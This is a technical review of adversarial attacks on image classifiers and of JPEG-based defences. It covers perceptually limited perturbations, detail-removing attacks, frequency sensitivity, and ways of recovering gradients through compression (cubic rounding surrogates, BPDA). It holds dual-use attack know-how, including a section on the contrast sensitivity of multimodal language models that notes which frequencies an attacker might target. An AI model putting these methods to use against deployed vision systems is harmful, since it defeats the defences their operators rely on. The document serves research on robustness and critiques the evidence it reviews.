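The difference matters for adversarial perturbations because a blur is linear. If g is a blur, then g(x + δ) = g(x) + g(δ), and the perturbation δ comes out the same whichever image x it accompanies. Rounding has no such property. Zhang and Gao (2021), in *Countering Adversarial Examples*, make this explicit by splitting a coefficient c into a whole number of steps and a remainder, c = nq + r. A perturbation d then gives

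round((c + d)/q) = n + round((r + d)/q)

so its effect depends on the remainder r, which comes from the image. Nobody can tell what quantization will do to a perturbation from the perturbation alone.

### A change that vanishes and a change that grows

At quality 50, the standard quantization step for coefficient (0,2) is 10. If the original coefficient is 2 and the attacker adds 1, the encoder rounds both 2 and 3 to 0, so the decoded coefficients are identical and the perturbation is removed.

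Suppose the original coefficient is 4.9 and the attacker adds 0.2. The encoder rounds 4.9 to 0 but 5.1 to 10. The attacker's change of 0.2 becomes a change of 10 in the image the network receives, fifty times as large.

An attacker can make such a change even though pixel values are whole numbers. Raising the two leftmost pixels of one row in a block by one grey level adds 0.23 to coefficient (0,2) and changes other coefficients slightly. This is enough to move a coefficient of 4.9 over the rounding boundary. The decoded block then contains a striped pattern of up to 1.6 grey levels across all 64 pixels.

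The computed table of Ahumada and colleagues implies a threshold of about 5.5 for this coefficient. The attacker's change of 0.2 is less than 4% of that. Rounding moves 4.9 down to 0 and 5.1 up to 10, and each of these shifts is 4.9, which is also below the threshold. But the decoded coefficients differ by 10, nearly twice the threshold. People could therefore in principle detect the difference between the decoded images, even though each may look just like its own input and the inputs may look just like each other.

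### How often a small change crosses a boundary

The two examples are extreme cases, and a short calculation shows what happens on average. Suppose that a coefficient is equally likely to lie anywhere within its rounding interval, which has width q. The attacker adds d, a positive amount smaller than q. The rounded value changes only if the coefficient was within d of the upper boundary, and this happens with probability d/q. When it does, the decoded coefficient jumps by a full step q. The average change is therefore

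(d/q) · q + (1 − d/q) · 0 = d

which is exactly what the attacker put in. Rounding has turned a small change everywhere into a large change in a few places, and the average has survived. The same holds for negative d, with the lower boundary in place of the upper one.

With a quantization step of 10 and a perturbation of 1, the rounded coefficient changes by 10 in about one block in ten and stays the same in the rest. If the attacker adds 1 to the same coefficient in all 784 blocks of a 224 by 224 image, it will change in about 78 of them, for a total change of about 784. If the blocks are independent, this total has a standard deviation of 84, or 11%. To the extent that a network adds up evidence from many blocks, as a linear classifier would, the perturbation shifts its output about as far as it would have without JPEG, plus some noise. This is only an approximation, because real networks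 are not linear.

The assumption of an even spread is reasonable when the coefficient varies over many steps. Peterson and colleagues note that for any smooth, single-peaked distribution of coefficients, rounding errors approach an even distribution as the step shrinks. But *Feature Distillation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) models the coefficients of natural images as normally or Laplace distributed around zero, with a different spread at each frequency. At high frequencies the spread is typically small and the step large, so most coefficients lie close to 0, far from any rounding boundary.

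The loss can be estimated. For a small d, the average change in the decoded coefficient is d · q times the sum of the probability densities at all the boundaries, ±q/2, ±3q/2 and so on. For a Laplace distribution with standard deviation σ, this works out as

average change = d · a / sinh(a), with a = q/(√2 · σ)

| Standard deviation of the coefficient | Share of a small perturbation that survives on average |
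|---|---|
| 2 steps | 98% |
| 1 step | 92% |
| half a step | 73% |
| a quarter of a step | 34% |
| a tenth of a step | 1.2% |

A (7,7) coefficient with a standard deviation of 10 and a step of 99 is close to the bottom row, and JPEG erases nearly all of a small perturbation there. A (0,2) coefficient with the same standard deviation and a step of 10 is in the second row, and JPEG preserves nearly all of the perturbation.

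Attackers do not need to limit their perturbations to high frequencies. Liu and colleagues found that perturbations from a simple one-step gradient attack were spread almost randomly over all 64 frequencies, so part of such a perturbation already falls where JPEG preserves it. Brightness is also a more promising channel for attackers than colour. Zhang and Gao found that in 10,000 ImageNet photographs, coefficients in the colour channels (Cb and Cr) vary much less than brightness coefficients, which suggests that rounding will erase faint noise more reliably in colour than in brightness.

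These averages also assume a perturbation chosen without regard to the image. An attacker who knows the quantization table can compute every remainder and concentrate on the coefficients that need the smallest push. If the remainders are spread evenly and the step is 10, about 4% of the 784 coefficients at (0,2) lie within 0.2 of a boundary, so the attacker can move about 31 coefficients by a full step with changes of only about 0.2 or less. Finding the combination of jumps that misleads the network is harder, because rounding has no useful gradient, and attacks through JPEG have to work around that.

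### When rounding does remove every small change

Rounding would be a dependable defence if every coefficient began in the middle of its interval. The attacker would then have to change a coefficient by at least q/2 to have any effect, which equals the visibility threshold t when q = 2t.

To arrange this, Liu and colleagues propose that the camera quantize the image before an attacker can touch it, and that the defender later quantize it again with the same steps. Every original coefficient is then already a multiple of q, apart from small errors from storing pixel values as whole numbers. They also show that changing each pixel by at most ε changes a coefficient by less than about 8ε, so a step larger than 16ε removes the whole perturbation.

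Under these conditions the argument is sound, but the steps have to be very large. A budget of 8 grey levels (8/255) requires steps above 128 at every frequency. The largest entry in the standard brightness table is 121, and the entry for (0,2) is only 10. With a step of 128, rounding errors at (0,2) could reach 64, more than eleven times the threshold, so the filter would discard much that people can see and that the network may need. The guarantee also does not hold for a photograph that did not come from the defender's own camera, because its coefficients can lie anywhere in their intervals. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the rounding error may then be larger than the perturbation that rounding was meant to remove.

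Even in an image that has not been quantized before, many high-frequency coefficients are close to 0. For these, the standard table can force an attacker to make a visible change, depending on the quality factor and the viewer's distance from the screen. At quality 50, an attacker has to raise a (7,7) coefficient from 0 to about 50 for the change to survive, well above the visibility threshold of 34.4 in the worked example at 60 cm. At quality 75, a change of about 25 is enough, which is below that threshold. But at 30 cm the threshold falls to about 6, so a change of 25 would be clearly visible on a plain background.

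### The image people see and the image the network receives

A person sees the altered image x̂, while the network receives its decoded version, JPEG(x̂). The quantization steps restrict only the decoded version, whose coefficients must be multiples of q. Shin and Song therefore limit the difference between x̂ and the original before compression, and let the decoded images differ by however much the rounding produces.

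The quantization table divides the space of possible images into boxes, and JPEG maps every image in a box to the box's centre. If the sides of a box are twice the visibility thresholds, no single component of an image inside it differs visibly from the centre. But two almost identical images on opposite sides of a boundary go to different centres, so quantization alone cannot force an attack to be visible. Larger boxes leave fewer images near a boundary, but any useful filter must have boundaries.

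A system could instead show its users the same decoded image that the network receives. The attacker's changes would then appear as whole quantization steps. At quality 75, a full step at (0,3) is about twice the visibility threshold for a plain background, so someone comparing the image with a clean copy might notice it. A user who sees only the decoded image can't make that comparison, and JPEG's ordinary rounding errors help hide the change.

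## Attacks that keep to frequencies people barely see

An attacker can limit what to add to an image by using the same thresholds that JPEG's quantization table uses to decide what to discard. This helps only if networks respond strongly to frequencies that people see poorly.

### A universal perturbation with 64 limits

In *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, Yingpeng Deng and Lina Karam compute a universal perturbation, a single pattern that makes a network err on most of the images to which an attacker adds it. They start from an older universal attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, limited to a change of 10 grey levels in any pixel value. Deng and Karam keep the search but replace the pixel limit with a separate limit for each of the 64 DCT coefficients, equal to twice that coefficient's visibility threshold t. The search goes through sample images one at a time:

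1. Split the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, compute their DCT coefficients and add the current perturbation to them.
2. Invert the DCT and give the resulting image to the network. Both transforms are linear, so the usual procedure for computing gradients also works for the coefficients.
3. Use the gradient to find a small extra change that moves the image towards a wrong class, and add it to the perturbation.
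4. Clip every coefficient of the perturbation to the range from −2t to 2t.
5. Go on to the next image. After the last one, invert the DCT to obtain the perturbation in pixels.

If a coefficient of the perturbation is d and step 3 adds u, step 4 turns it into

d ← min(2t, max(−2t, d + u))

Deng and Karam attack one frequency band at a time by setting the limit to zero for every frequency outside it. They sort the 64 patterns into bands by the sum of their indices, k₁ + k₂. Sums from 0 to 3 form the low band, 4 to 10 the middle band and 11 to 14 the high band.

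They computed the perturbations from 10,000 random training images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested them on all 50,000 validation images. Their measure is the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes. This is not the complement of robust accuracy, because an image that the network already misclassified also counts if the wrong answer changes. The fooling rates for six common classifiers, in per cent, were:

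| Network | Pixel limit of 10 | Middle band | Middle and high bands | All bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 84.8 | 86.4 | 90.1 | 93.5 |
| VGG19 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 90.3 | 94.5 |
| ResNet50 | 84.2 | 84.9 | 91.7 | 93.6 |
| ResNet152 | 77.0 | 83.1 | 90.2 | 92.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.4 | 72.8 | 82.3 | 85.8 |
| Inception3 | 55.1 | 60.9 | 71.3 | 82.7 |

The perturbations in the last column can change pixel values more than the baseline's can. If every coefficient were at its limit, the root-mean-square pixel change would be 23.5 grey levels, while the baseline's cannot exceed 10. Part of their advantage may come from this larger size.

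Deng and Karam found that perturbing the middle band alone worked far better than perturbing the low or the high band alone. This is weak evidence about which frequencies the networks are most sensitive to, because the middle band contains 44 of the 64 patterns and the other two contain only 10 each. However, the high band's limits allowed a larger change in pixel values, with a root-mean-square of 17.9 grey levels against 13.7 for the middle band and 6.7 for the low band, and it still fooled the network less often than the middle band.

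The finished perturbations also show that the limits restrict the attack most at low frequencies. Many low-frequency coefficients ended up exactly at their limits, while those at higher frequencies tended to settle closer to zero. Deng and Karam infer that the most damaging low-frequency changes lie beyond the limits, where people would see them.

Deng and Karam describe the perturbation in the middle and high bands as nearly imperceptible, and say the one in all bands is about as noticeable as the baseline. They judged this by looking at example images themselves and did not test it with participants. The low-frequency perturbation appeared mainly as colour artefacts. A likely reason is that the limits follow brightness sensitivity and so rise from 7.8 at (0,3) to 24.5 at (0,1), which is too high to keep a broad tint from showing.

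The perturbations also work on networks they were not computed for. The middle-and-high perturbation for ResNet152 fooled VGG16, VGG19, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet 71% of the time on average, compared with 52% for the baseline. Against a defence that repairs damaged features inside the network, the all-band perturbation lowered VGG16's accuracy from 66.3% to 51.1%, but ResNet152's only from 79.0% to 74.2%. The defence's developer ran these tests with perturbations supplied by Deng and Karam, who do not describe optimising them against the defence, so an adaptive attack might have lowered accuracy further.

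### Thresholds that follow the image

A universal perturbation is the same for every image, so it cannot be tailored to the texture of any particular one. Wang and colleagues compute a new perturbation for each image and adjust the thresholds to the image's content. They use this method for transfer attacks, in which the attacker has no access to the target network, computes the perturbation on a substitute and relies on the target making the same mistake. Transfer attacks usually need larger perturbations than white-box attacks, which makes visibility a more serious problem.

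In the pixel version, J is a map of just-noticeable differences, g is the gradient computed on the substitute and T is the number of steps:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (α/T) · J · sign(g)

With α = 1, no pixel would exceed its threshold. Wang and colleagues use values from 2.2 to 2.35, so a pixel can change by more than twice its threshold. The frequency version does the same with DCT coefficients but uses the gradient itself instead of its sign. The size of each step then varies with the gradient, so we can no longer tell from the multiplier how far a coefficient can exceed its threshold.

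Wang and colleagues tested both versions on 1,000 ImageNet images and six target networks. Three of the targets had undergone adversarial training, in which developers train a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. For a fair comparison of visibility, they tuned each version until its average success matched that of the original attack. Ten volunteers then saw altered images beside the originals for two seconds per pair and rated the quality from 1 (bad and very disturbing) to 5 (almost imperceptible distortion). For the strongest of the three attacks they adapted, the results were:

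| Limit on the perturbation | Success, ordinary networks | Success, adversarially trained networks | Average success | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every pixel, 14/255 | 66.9% | 32.1% | 49.5% | 2.15 |
| Pixel thresholds | 66.5% | 34.1% | 50.3% | 3.15 |
| Frequency thresholds | 55.2% | 45.8% | 50.5% | 3.58 |

Ten volunteers is a small sample, but the difference is large and in the same direction for all three attacks. A rating of 3.58 lies between "acceptable" and "slight" distortion, so the volunteers did notice some distortion, at least when the original was next to it. Wang and colleagues call the images almost imperceptible, a more favorable description than the ratings support.

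They also say that the improvement in quality does not make the attack less effective, which is true on average but not against ordinary networks. The frequency version's success rate is about 12 percentage points lower on ordinary networks and about 14 points higher on adversarially trained ones. The perceptual weighting may not be responsible for this shift, because the frequency version also drops the sign operation and the experiment does not separate the two changes.

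Wang and colleagues also compared the attacks at equal quality, by reducing the original attacks until their automatic quality score matched that of the new versions. The frequency version then succeeded 10.1 to 13.1 percentage points more often than the originals, and the pixel version 1.9 to 4.5 points more often.

### Taking detail away

An attacker can also cause a network to make errors by coarsening an image's existing detail. *AdvDrop* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) does this with JPEG's rounding, but lets the attacker optimise the table of quantization steps. All steps start at 1, and the gradient determines which to enlarge, by at most ε.

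Rounding has no useful gradient, so during the search Duan and colleagues replace it with a smooth staircase function, which they gradually sharpen until it is almost identical to true rounding. The attack's success rate was 5.0% with ordinary rounding in the search, 65.2% with an older surrogate by Shin and Song, and 97.2% with the staircase.

They attacked 2,000 ImageNet photographs that ResNet50 had classified correctly:

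| Maximum increase in a step (ε) | Success, any wrong class | Success, a chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.55% | 97.20% |
| 60 | 99.85% | 99.45% |
| 100 | 100% | 99.95% |

Human insensitivity to fine detail motivates the attack, but the same limit, ε, applies to all 64 coefficients, so it is not a perceptual budget. With ε = 20, a quantization step can grow to about 21, and rounding can then move a coefficient by up to 10.5. On the display in the earlier worked example, seen from 60 cm, this change is 2.7 times the visibility threshold for (0,3) but less than a third of the threshold for (7,7). With ε = 100, the change at (0,3) can reach about 13 times its threshold. Rounding also strengthens some coefficients while erasing others, so the attack does not only remove detail.

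In practice the attack removed more high-frequency detail than low-frequency detail. Duan and colleagues scored the images with the perceptual metric LPIPS and found them closer to the originals than images made with PGD. They did not have human participants judge the images.

Filters that remove added noise are poorly suited to an attack of this type. After JPEG compression at quality 30, 82.6% of the AdvDrop images still fooled the network, compared with 70.5% of the PGD images. However, AdvDrop was at its loosest setting, while PGD had a budget of only 4/255. An adversarially trained network misclassified 44.5% of the AdvDrop images and between 41.6% and 43.0% of the images from each of the six other attacks in the same test. Such similar rates suggest that the network would have misclassified many of these photographs without any attack.

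An attacker can also edit the coefficients stored in a JPEG file. The decoder then reproduces the edits exactly, and only a later recompression can disturb them. But the smallest edit changes a coefficient by one quantization step, so its visibility depends on the quality factor. On the same display, a one-step edit at (0,3) or (7,7) exceeds its visibility threshold at quality 50 and 75 but stays below it at quality 90. In a heavily compressed file, an attacker has to rely on the image to mask the changes or accept that people may see them.

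### Combining existing attacks under a perceptual score

*DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) combines ten existing attacks, most of which use a pixel norm, and leaves frequency out of the attacker's budget. It runs each attack on the image and takes a weighted average of the results. The next stage runs the same attacks on that average, with different weights. Alongside the attacks, each stage has an option that returns the image unchanged, so the search can skip a stage.

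The only things to optimise are the weights, which are positive and add up to 1 at each stage. Nafi and colleagues adjust them by gradient descent to minimise

1.3 · p + 1.0 · (1 − SSIM)

where p is the network's confidence in the correct class and SSIM is the structural similarity between the altered image and the original.

On an adversarially trained classifier for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the combined attack had an average success rate of 99.77% and an SSIM of 0.944. AdvAD, a recent attack that uses an image-generating diffusion model, reached 79.14% with an SSIM of 0.832. The average covers the network with no input cleaning and with four cleaning methods, including JPEG compression.

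These figures do not show that adversarial training failed at its intended budget. The base attacks with an l-infinity budget are limited to 7/255, but each stage starts from the previous stage's output, so the total change can exceed 7/255. Nafi and colleagues intend SSIM to be the real budget, but they acknowledge that they cannot clip an image to a fixed SSIM the way PGD clips pixels.

All the evidence on visibility comes from computed scores, one of which the attack optimises. The supplement to *DASH* reports a check that replaced SSIM with LPIPS in the objective. Success stayed almost the same, at 99.84%, but the LPIPS distance was 0.0155, slightly worse than the 0.0139 obtained by optimising SSIM. This is odd, because the search was minimising LPIPS. Perhaps a few weights give too little control over the image for the choice of score to matter much. The supplement also shows that training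 moved weight away from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which preserves images well, towards attacks that fool the network more confidently, and that this slightly reduced similarity. No one tested whether people would notice the difference.

### Which frequencies networks depend on

A high visibility threshold is valuable to an attacker only if the network responds at that frequency. For a small change, the network's loss rises by roughly the gradient times the change, so the most an attacker can gain from one coefficient is

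|gradient| × visibility threshold

The threshold for (7,7) is nearly nine times the threshold for (0,3), so an attacker would still gain slightly more at (7,7) even if the network were eight times less sensitive to it.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) mapped this sensitivity by adding a single wave pattern of fixed L2 size to test images and recording the error rate for each frequency and orientation. A normally trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but somewhat increased them at the lowest. *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training* (2022) found the same trade-off with a different training method.

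The patterns in these maps are strong, with a root-mean-square change of at least 18 grey levels on the small CIFAR-10 images. They are also fixed rather than optimised for each image, so the maps show general sensitivity, not the effect of the best attack at each frequency.

The fine detail in high frequencies helps networks recognise objects. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on images stripped of nearly everything except the finest detail. What remained was almost invisible to people, yet the networks classified more than half of the images correctly. With only the coarsest content, which looked like blobs of colour, accuracy was still above 30%.

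A shift towards low frequencies can reduce accuracy even when there is no attacker. Loss of contrast, like fog, mostly affects low frequencies, and adversarial training lowered a network's accuracy on images with severely reduced contrast from 85.66% to 55.29%.

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether attackers can exploit this shift. They restricted a strong iterative attack with a budget of 16/255 to low frequencies by computing the DCT of the whole perturbation and setting all other coefficients to zero. To check that any benefit didn't come just from searching fewer coefficients, they also restricted the attack to the same number of middle-frequency, high-frequency or randomly chosen coefficients. The low-frequency version outperformed all three.

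Restricting the attack to low frequencies did not improve on the unrestricted attack against ordinary networks and could make it less successful. The restriction often helped against an adversarially trained network, especially when the attack had only one step or aimed at a particular class. Sharma and colleagues conclude that their adversarially trained ImageNet networks were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones.

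This does not hold on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. There, every reduction in the frequency range weakened the attack. White-box success against an adversarially trained network fell from 54.6% with all frequencies to 37.0% with the lowest 8 by 8 coefficients and 26.5% with the lowest 4 by 4. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the narrower range of frequencies in such small images. The ImageNet defences they tested also date from 2017, so newer training methods may have reduced the weakness to low-frequency attacks.

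Sharma and colleagues could see the low-frequency perturbations at 16/255, although the objects in the images remained recognisable. The contrast sensitivity function explains why the perturbations were visible. For images 299 pixels wide, one of their main settings keeps the lowest 128 frequencies in each direction. On the display in the worked example, viewed from 60 cm, these frequencies extend to about 7 cycles per degree, so they include the peak of human sensitivity at 5.4.

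The word also means different things in different papers. The same 128 frequencies extend to an index of about 3.4 in an 8 by 8 block, so they include some of the patterns in Deng and Karam's middle band. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to from their labels.

Sharma and colleagues considered the unrestricted perturbations at 16/255 imperceptible, again from their own inspection. Volunteers in Wang and colleagues' study rated ordinary attacks at a slightly smaller budget, 14/255, and the average ratings were between 1.79 and 2.15, where 2 means poor quality with disturbing artefacts. The low-frequency perturbations may well be more visible, but that doesn't show that the unrestricted ones are imperceptible.

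### Contrast sensitivity of multimodal language models

The classifiers in these studies only assign labels. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models that accept images and answer questions in words, much as one would test a person. They showed each model patches of noise restricted to a narrow band of frequencies, varied the contrast and asked whether the image contained a pattern. They took the threshold to be the contrast at which the model answered "yes" half the time.

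None of the models matched the human contrast sensitivity function in both shape and scale. The correlation with the human curve, which measures similarity of shape, ranged from 0.31 for the larger version of Qwen2.5-VL to 0.86 for the smaller one. Although the smaller version came closest to the human curve in shape, it had one of the two largest errors in absolute sensitivity. Most models were less sensitive than people at low frequencies, and some were more sensitive at high frequencies.

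These curves may be unreliable for three reasons. Changing the wording of the question, for example from "pattern" to "structure", altered some models' answers considerably. A yes-or-no question also mixes a model's sensitivity with its tendency to answer "yes", a problem that the two-interval tests for human observers avoid. Finally, because a model has no viewing distance, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues had to assume one value, 64 pixels per degree. Assuming 32 would halve every frequency on the curve and change its correlation with the human curve.

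The curves did predict some errors. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues added noise of equal strength at different frequencies to photographs and measured how far classification accuracy fell. They present results for two models, both from the InternVL3 family. In each, accuracy fell most at the frequency to which the model was most sensitive. They call the noise adversarial, but it is random and not optimised against the model. The result suggests which frequencies an attacker might try first, but this would need to be tested with an actual attack.

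### Whether adversarial perturbations are a high-frequency phenomenon

The claim is roughly right for standard attacks on ordinarily trained networks. Yin and colleagues found that the perturbations these attacks produce are comparatively high in frequency, and *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) reports that both white-box and black-box attacks focus mainly on high-frequency components. In *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021), attacks confined to high frequencies also succeeded with smaller perturbations than attacks confined to low ones. There are exceptions. For example, Liu and colleagues found that the perturbations from a one-step attack were spread almost randomly over all 64 frequencies.

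The claim is wrong about what an attacker needs. Perturbations in the middle band were enough to fool ResNet50 on 84.9% of images, and low-frequency ones were enough against adversarially trained networks. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that perturbations remained harmful after either their high or their low frequencies were filtered out, and that their frequency content depends on the dataset and the network's frequency bias. Because an attacker follows the network's gradient, the perturbations shift to different frequencies when a defender changes which ones the network relies on.

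A filter that removes only high frequencies therefore offers little protection against an attacker who knows about it. If a defender sets Deng and Karam's high band to zero in every block, a perturbation in the middle band still passes through unchanged. If ResNet50 treats the filtered photographs much like the originals, the fooling rate will drop from 91.7% to about 84.9%, the rate the attacker achieves without the high band.

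An attacker may not need to know which filter is in place. Sharma and colleagues computed perturbations on an adversarially trained network, then filtered its input with each of the top four defences from a 2017 competition. These included the winning entry, a trained denoiser, and median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours to suppress fine noise. The four filters did much better against ordinary perturbations than against low-frequency ones, where they added almost no protection and the denoiser added none.

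The defender can filter out more of the spectrum, but this also removes information that the network uses. Duan and colleagues removed one band at a time from photographs that the network had classified correctly. Accuracy was 86.5% without the high frequencies, 84.4% without the middle ones and 30.0% without the low ones. Yin and colleagues found that putting a low-pass filter in front of a network improved its performance on noisy and blurred images but worsened it on images with fog or reduced contrast.

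Sharma and colleagues themselves argue that such a filter could still help. If a network relies only on low frequencies, attackers must use frequencies that people see well, and the defender might gain robustness to imperceptible perturbations without adversarial training. But Sharma and colleagues tested nothing smaller than 16/255 on ImageNet, and low-frequency perturbations too small to see might still fool the network. On the display in the worked example, single patterns in Deng and Karam's low band become visible when they change pixels by 0.7 to 2.2 grey levels. A low-pass filter lets through changes this small as well as larger ones, so the network would have to withstand them without the filter's help.

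## JPEG compression as a defence, and attacks optimised through it

JPEG compression appealed to defenders because it was already widely available and ran quickly. Between 2016 and 2018, several groups reported that compressing an image before classifying it restored much of the accuracy lost to an attack. However, the attacks they tested did not account for the compression. When attackers began to optimise perturbations through the compression, most of the benefit disappeared.

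### Tests against attackers who ignored the compression

Image collections such as ImageNet consist of JPEG files, so a network trained on them learns only from images that JPEG can produce. An adversarial perturbation will almost certainly take an image out of that set. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) asked whether compressing the image again would return it to the set. They attacked OverFeat, an early ImageNet classifier, with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel value by the full budget in a single step. They then compressed the result at quality 75.

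Compression raised accuracy on attacked images from 23% to 48% at a budget of 1/255, from 11% to 26% at 5/255 and from 9% to 17% at 10/255. Accuracy was 58% with neither an attack nor compression. In a control experiment, Dziugaite and colleagues shuffled the change that JPEG had made to each attacked image among the pixel positions, then added the shuffled version to the image instead of compressing it. This lowered accuracy at 1/255 from 23% to 7%, which showed that the benefit of compression did not come from disturbing the perturbation with just any noise.

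They concluded that JPEG was far from a solution, partly because even their largest perturbations were barely visible. Yet they wrote in the caption to their example images that the noise becomes apparent at 5/255 and 10/255. They measured accuracy but didn't ask any viewers whether they could see the noise, so the experiment provides very little evidence about visibility.

Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, tested JPEG compression as a defence on CIFAR-10 and a collection of German traffic signs. Strong compression leaves artefacts that confuse a network, so they retrained theirs on compressed images, a step they called vaccination. They trained nine such networks, each for a different quality factor from 100 down to 20. Each network classified nine compressed versions of the input, and the majority of the 81 votes decided the class.

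| Test images | Accuracy, original network | Accuracy, 81 votes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 82.88% | 83.19% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 28.97% | 79.57% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 27.44% | 82.71% |
| Traffic signs, no attack | 97.83% | 98.59% |
| Traffic signs, FGSM | 41.00% | 73.37% |
| Traffic signs, DeepFool | 68.19% | 91.70% |

The DeepFool attack searches for the smallest change that moves an image into another class. Retraining and voting removed the usual loss of accuracy on unattacked images. But the perturbations in the table were generated against the original network, so the attacker had optimised against neither the compression nor the nine voting networks. Das and colleagues suggested that the defender could switch to another set of quality factors if an attacker learned of the scheme. The defence would then depend on a secret, contrary to Kerckhoffs' principle.

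In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) compared JPEG at quality 75 with four other ways of preprocessing ImageNet photographs. Their attackers knew the network's weights but not the preprocessing. They plotted JPEG's results without printing the numbers, but described JPEG as a weak defence once attackers can compute perturbations on the network retrained on compressed images.

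Two other methods did better. One discards random pixels and rebuilds the simplest image that fits the rest, and the other replaces every patch with a similar patch from a store of clean photographs. Guo and colleagues attributed this to two properties. Both methods are hard to differentiate, as JPEG is, so an attacker can't easily include them in the gradient. Unlike JPEG, they are also random, so the attack has to work across a range of possible outputs.

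### Random quality in every block

*SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) adds randomness to JPEG compression. For each block of 8 by 8 pixels, it picks a quality factor of 20, 40, 60 or 80 at random. Four networks, each retrained on images compressed at one of these settings, then vote on the class. Preprocessing all 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 150 seconds.

The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network in per cent. The iterative attack repeats FGSM in steps and is very similar to PGD. FGSM and the iterative attack both had a budget of 4/255.

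| Defence | No attack | DeepFool | FGSM | Iterative FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.59 | 9.78 | 18.40 | 7.49 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 74.95 | 74.41 | 44.00 | 52.52 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 74.23 | 73.88 | 46.66 | 57.86 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 72.32 | 71.91 | 50.53 | 61.47 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.72 | 67.34 | 55.81 | 62.43 |
| SHIELD | 72.11 | 71.88 | 59.29 | 65.63 |

SHIELD lowers clean accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points, less than half the drop from plain JPEG at quality 20, and it does better than any single quality factor against the two FGSM attacks. Against DeepFool, however, the best setting in the table is plain JPEG at quality 100, where every quantization step is 1 and JPEG discards almost nothing. This setting recovers 98% of the accuracy that DeepFool removes, which is the paper's headline figure.

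DeepFool stops as soon as the image crosses the boundary between two classes. Its perturbations were about 27 times smaller than those of iterative FGSM, and almost any disturbance could push the image back across it. JPEG's success against DeepFool is therefore poor evidence that compression based on a model of human vision selectively removes adversarial perturbations.

Das and colleagues knew that others had begun to optimise attacks through JPEG compression. They did not test such an attack on SHIELD themselves, but noted that the published test covered only 1,000 images and that it was unclear whether the method would work against SHIELD's randomness.

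### A quantization table fitted to the network

In *Feature Distillation*, Liu and colleagues argue that a defence should preserve the patterns that the network needs, rather than those that people see well, which the standard JPEG table preserves. They measured how much each of the 64 DCT coefficients varies in natural images, reasoning that a network learns most from those that vary most. They set a quantization step of 20 for the 15 most variable coefficients and 30 for the other 49.

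This table is nearly flat compared with the standard table at quality 50, whose steps run from 10 to 121. It rounds broad patterns more coarsely and fine ones less coarsely, so the filter largely no longer models what people see. On the display in the worked example, rounding with a step of 20 can change coefficient (0,3) by 10, about 2.6 times its visibility threshold. With a step of 30, the change at (7,7) stays below half of its threshold.

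Against six attacks that ignored the defence, a MobileNet classifier averaged 3.5% accuracy without protection, 21% with JPEG at quality 90 and 56% with the new table. Clean accuracy fell from 69.5% to 68.5%. The version in which the camera had already quantized the image with the same steps averaged 91%. Each figure is based on 100 images per attack.

Zhang and Gao later combined an iteratively optimised table with retraining on compressed images. They also dropped the conversion from red, green and blue to brightness and colour, which removed the part of JPEG that relies on people seeing fine colour detail poorly.

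### How attackers recover a gradient

Software computes the gradient for each pixel by multiplying the derivatives of every stage between the loss and that pixel. Rounding is a step function whose derivative is zero between jumps, so the whole product is zero.

Shin and Song replace the staircase with a curve that has a slope. For a coefficient of x quantization steps they compute

round(x) + (x − round(x))³

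The approximation round(x) + (x − round(x))³, where x is a coefficient divided by its quantisation step, never differs from true rounding by more than 0.125 of a step. Its slope is 3(x − round(x))², which is zero in the middle of a rounding interval and rises to 0.75 at the boundaries. With a step of 10, a coefficient of 4.9 has a slope of 0.72 and a coefficient of 2 has a slope of 0.12. The attack therefore concentrates on coefficients near a boundary. The other stages of JPEG are easy to differentiate, so an ordinary gradient attack can now run through the entire defence.

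If the image is already a JPEG with the same quantisation table and block positions, every coefficient starts in the middle of its interval, where the curve's slope is zero. The attack then gets almost no gradient at its first step. A small random change to the image at the start would fix this.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes a more general method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the true defence in the forward direction, so the network receives a genuinely compressed image, and substitutes something differentiable only when computing the gradient. If the filter g returns an image close to its input, the simplest substitute is to pretend that g does nothing:

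gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f, evaluated at g(x)

In the straight-through method, the attacker compresses the current image, computes the network's gradient on the compressed version and uses it to update the uncompressed one. Each step points in a slightly wrong direction, but the errors tend to average out over many steps.

The straight-through method ignores the rounding and assumes a slope of 1, which matches the staircase's average slope over many blocks. The earlier calculation with evenly spread coefficients showed that a small change of d at the input changes the output by d on average. The cubic curve has an average slope of only 0.25, because it leaves out the jump at each boundary.

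For fine patterns, however, the cubic curve is more accurate than the straight-through method. If a coefficient's standard deviation is a tenth of a quantization step, about 1.2% of a small perturbation survives on average. The cubic curve's average slope is about 3% in this case, while the straight-through method uses 100%. An attacker who relies on the straight-through method will therefore use part of the perturbation budget on fine detail that JPEG erases, and this waste grows as the compression gets coarser.

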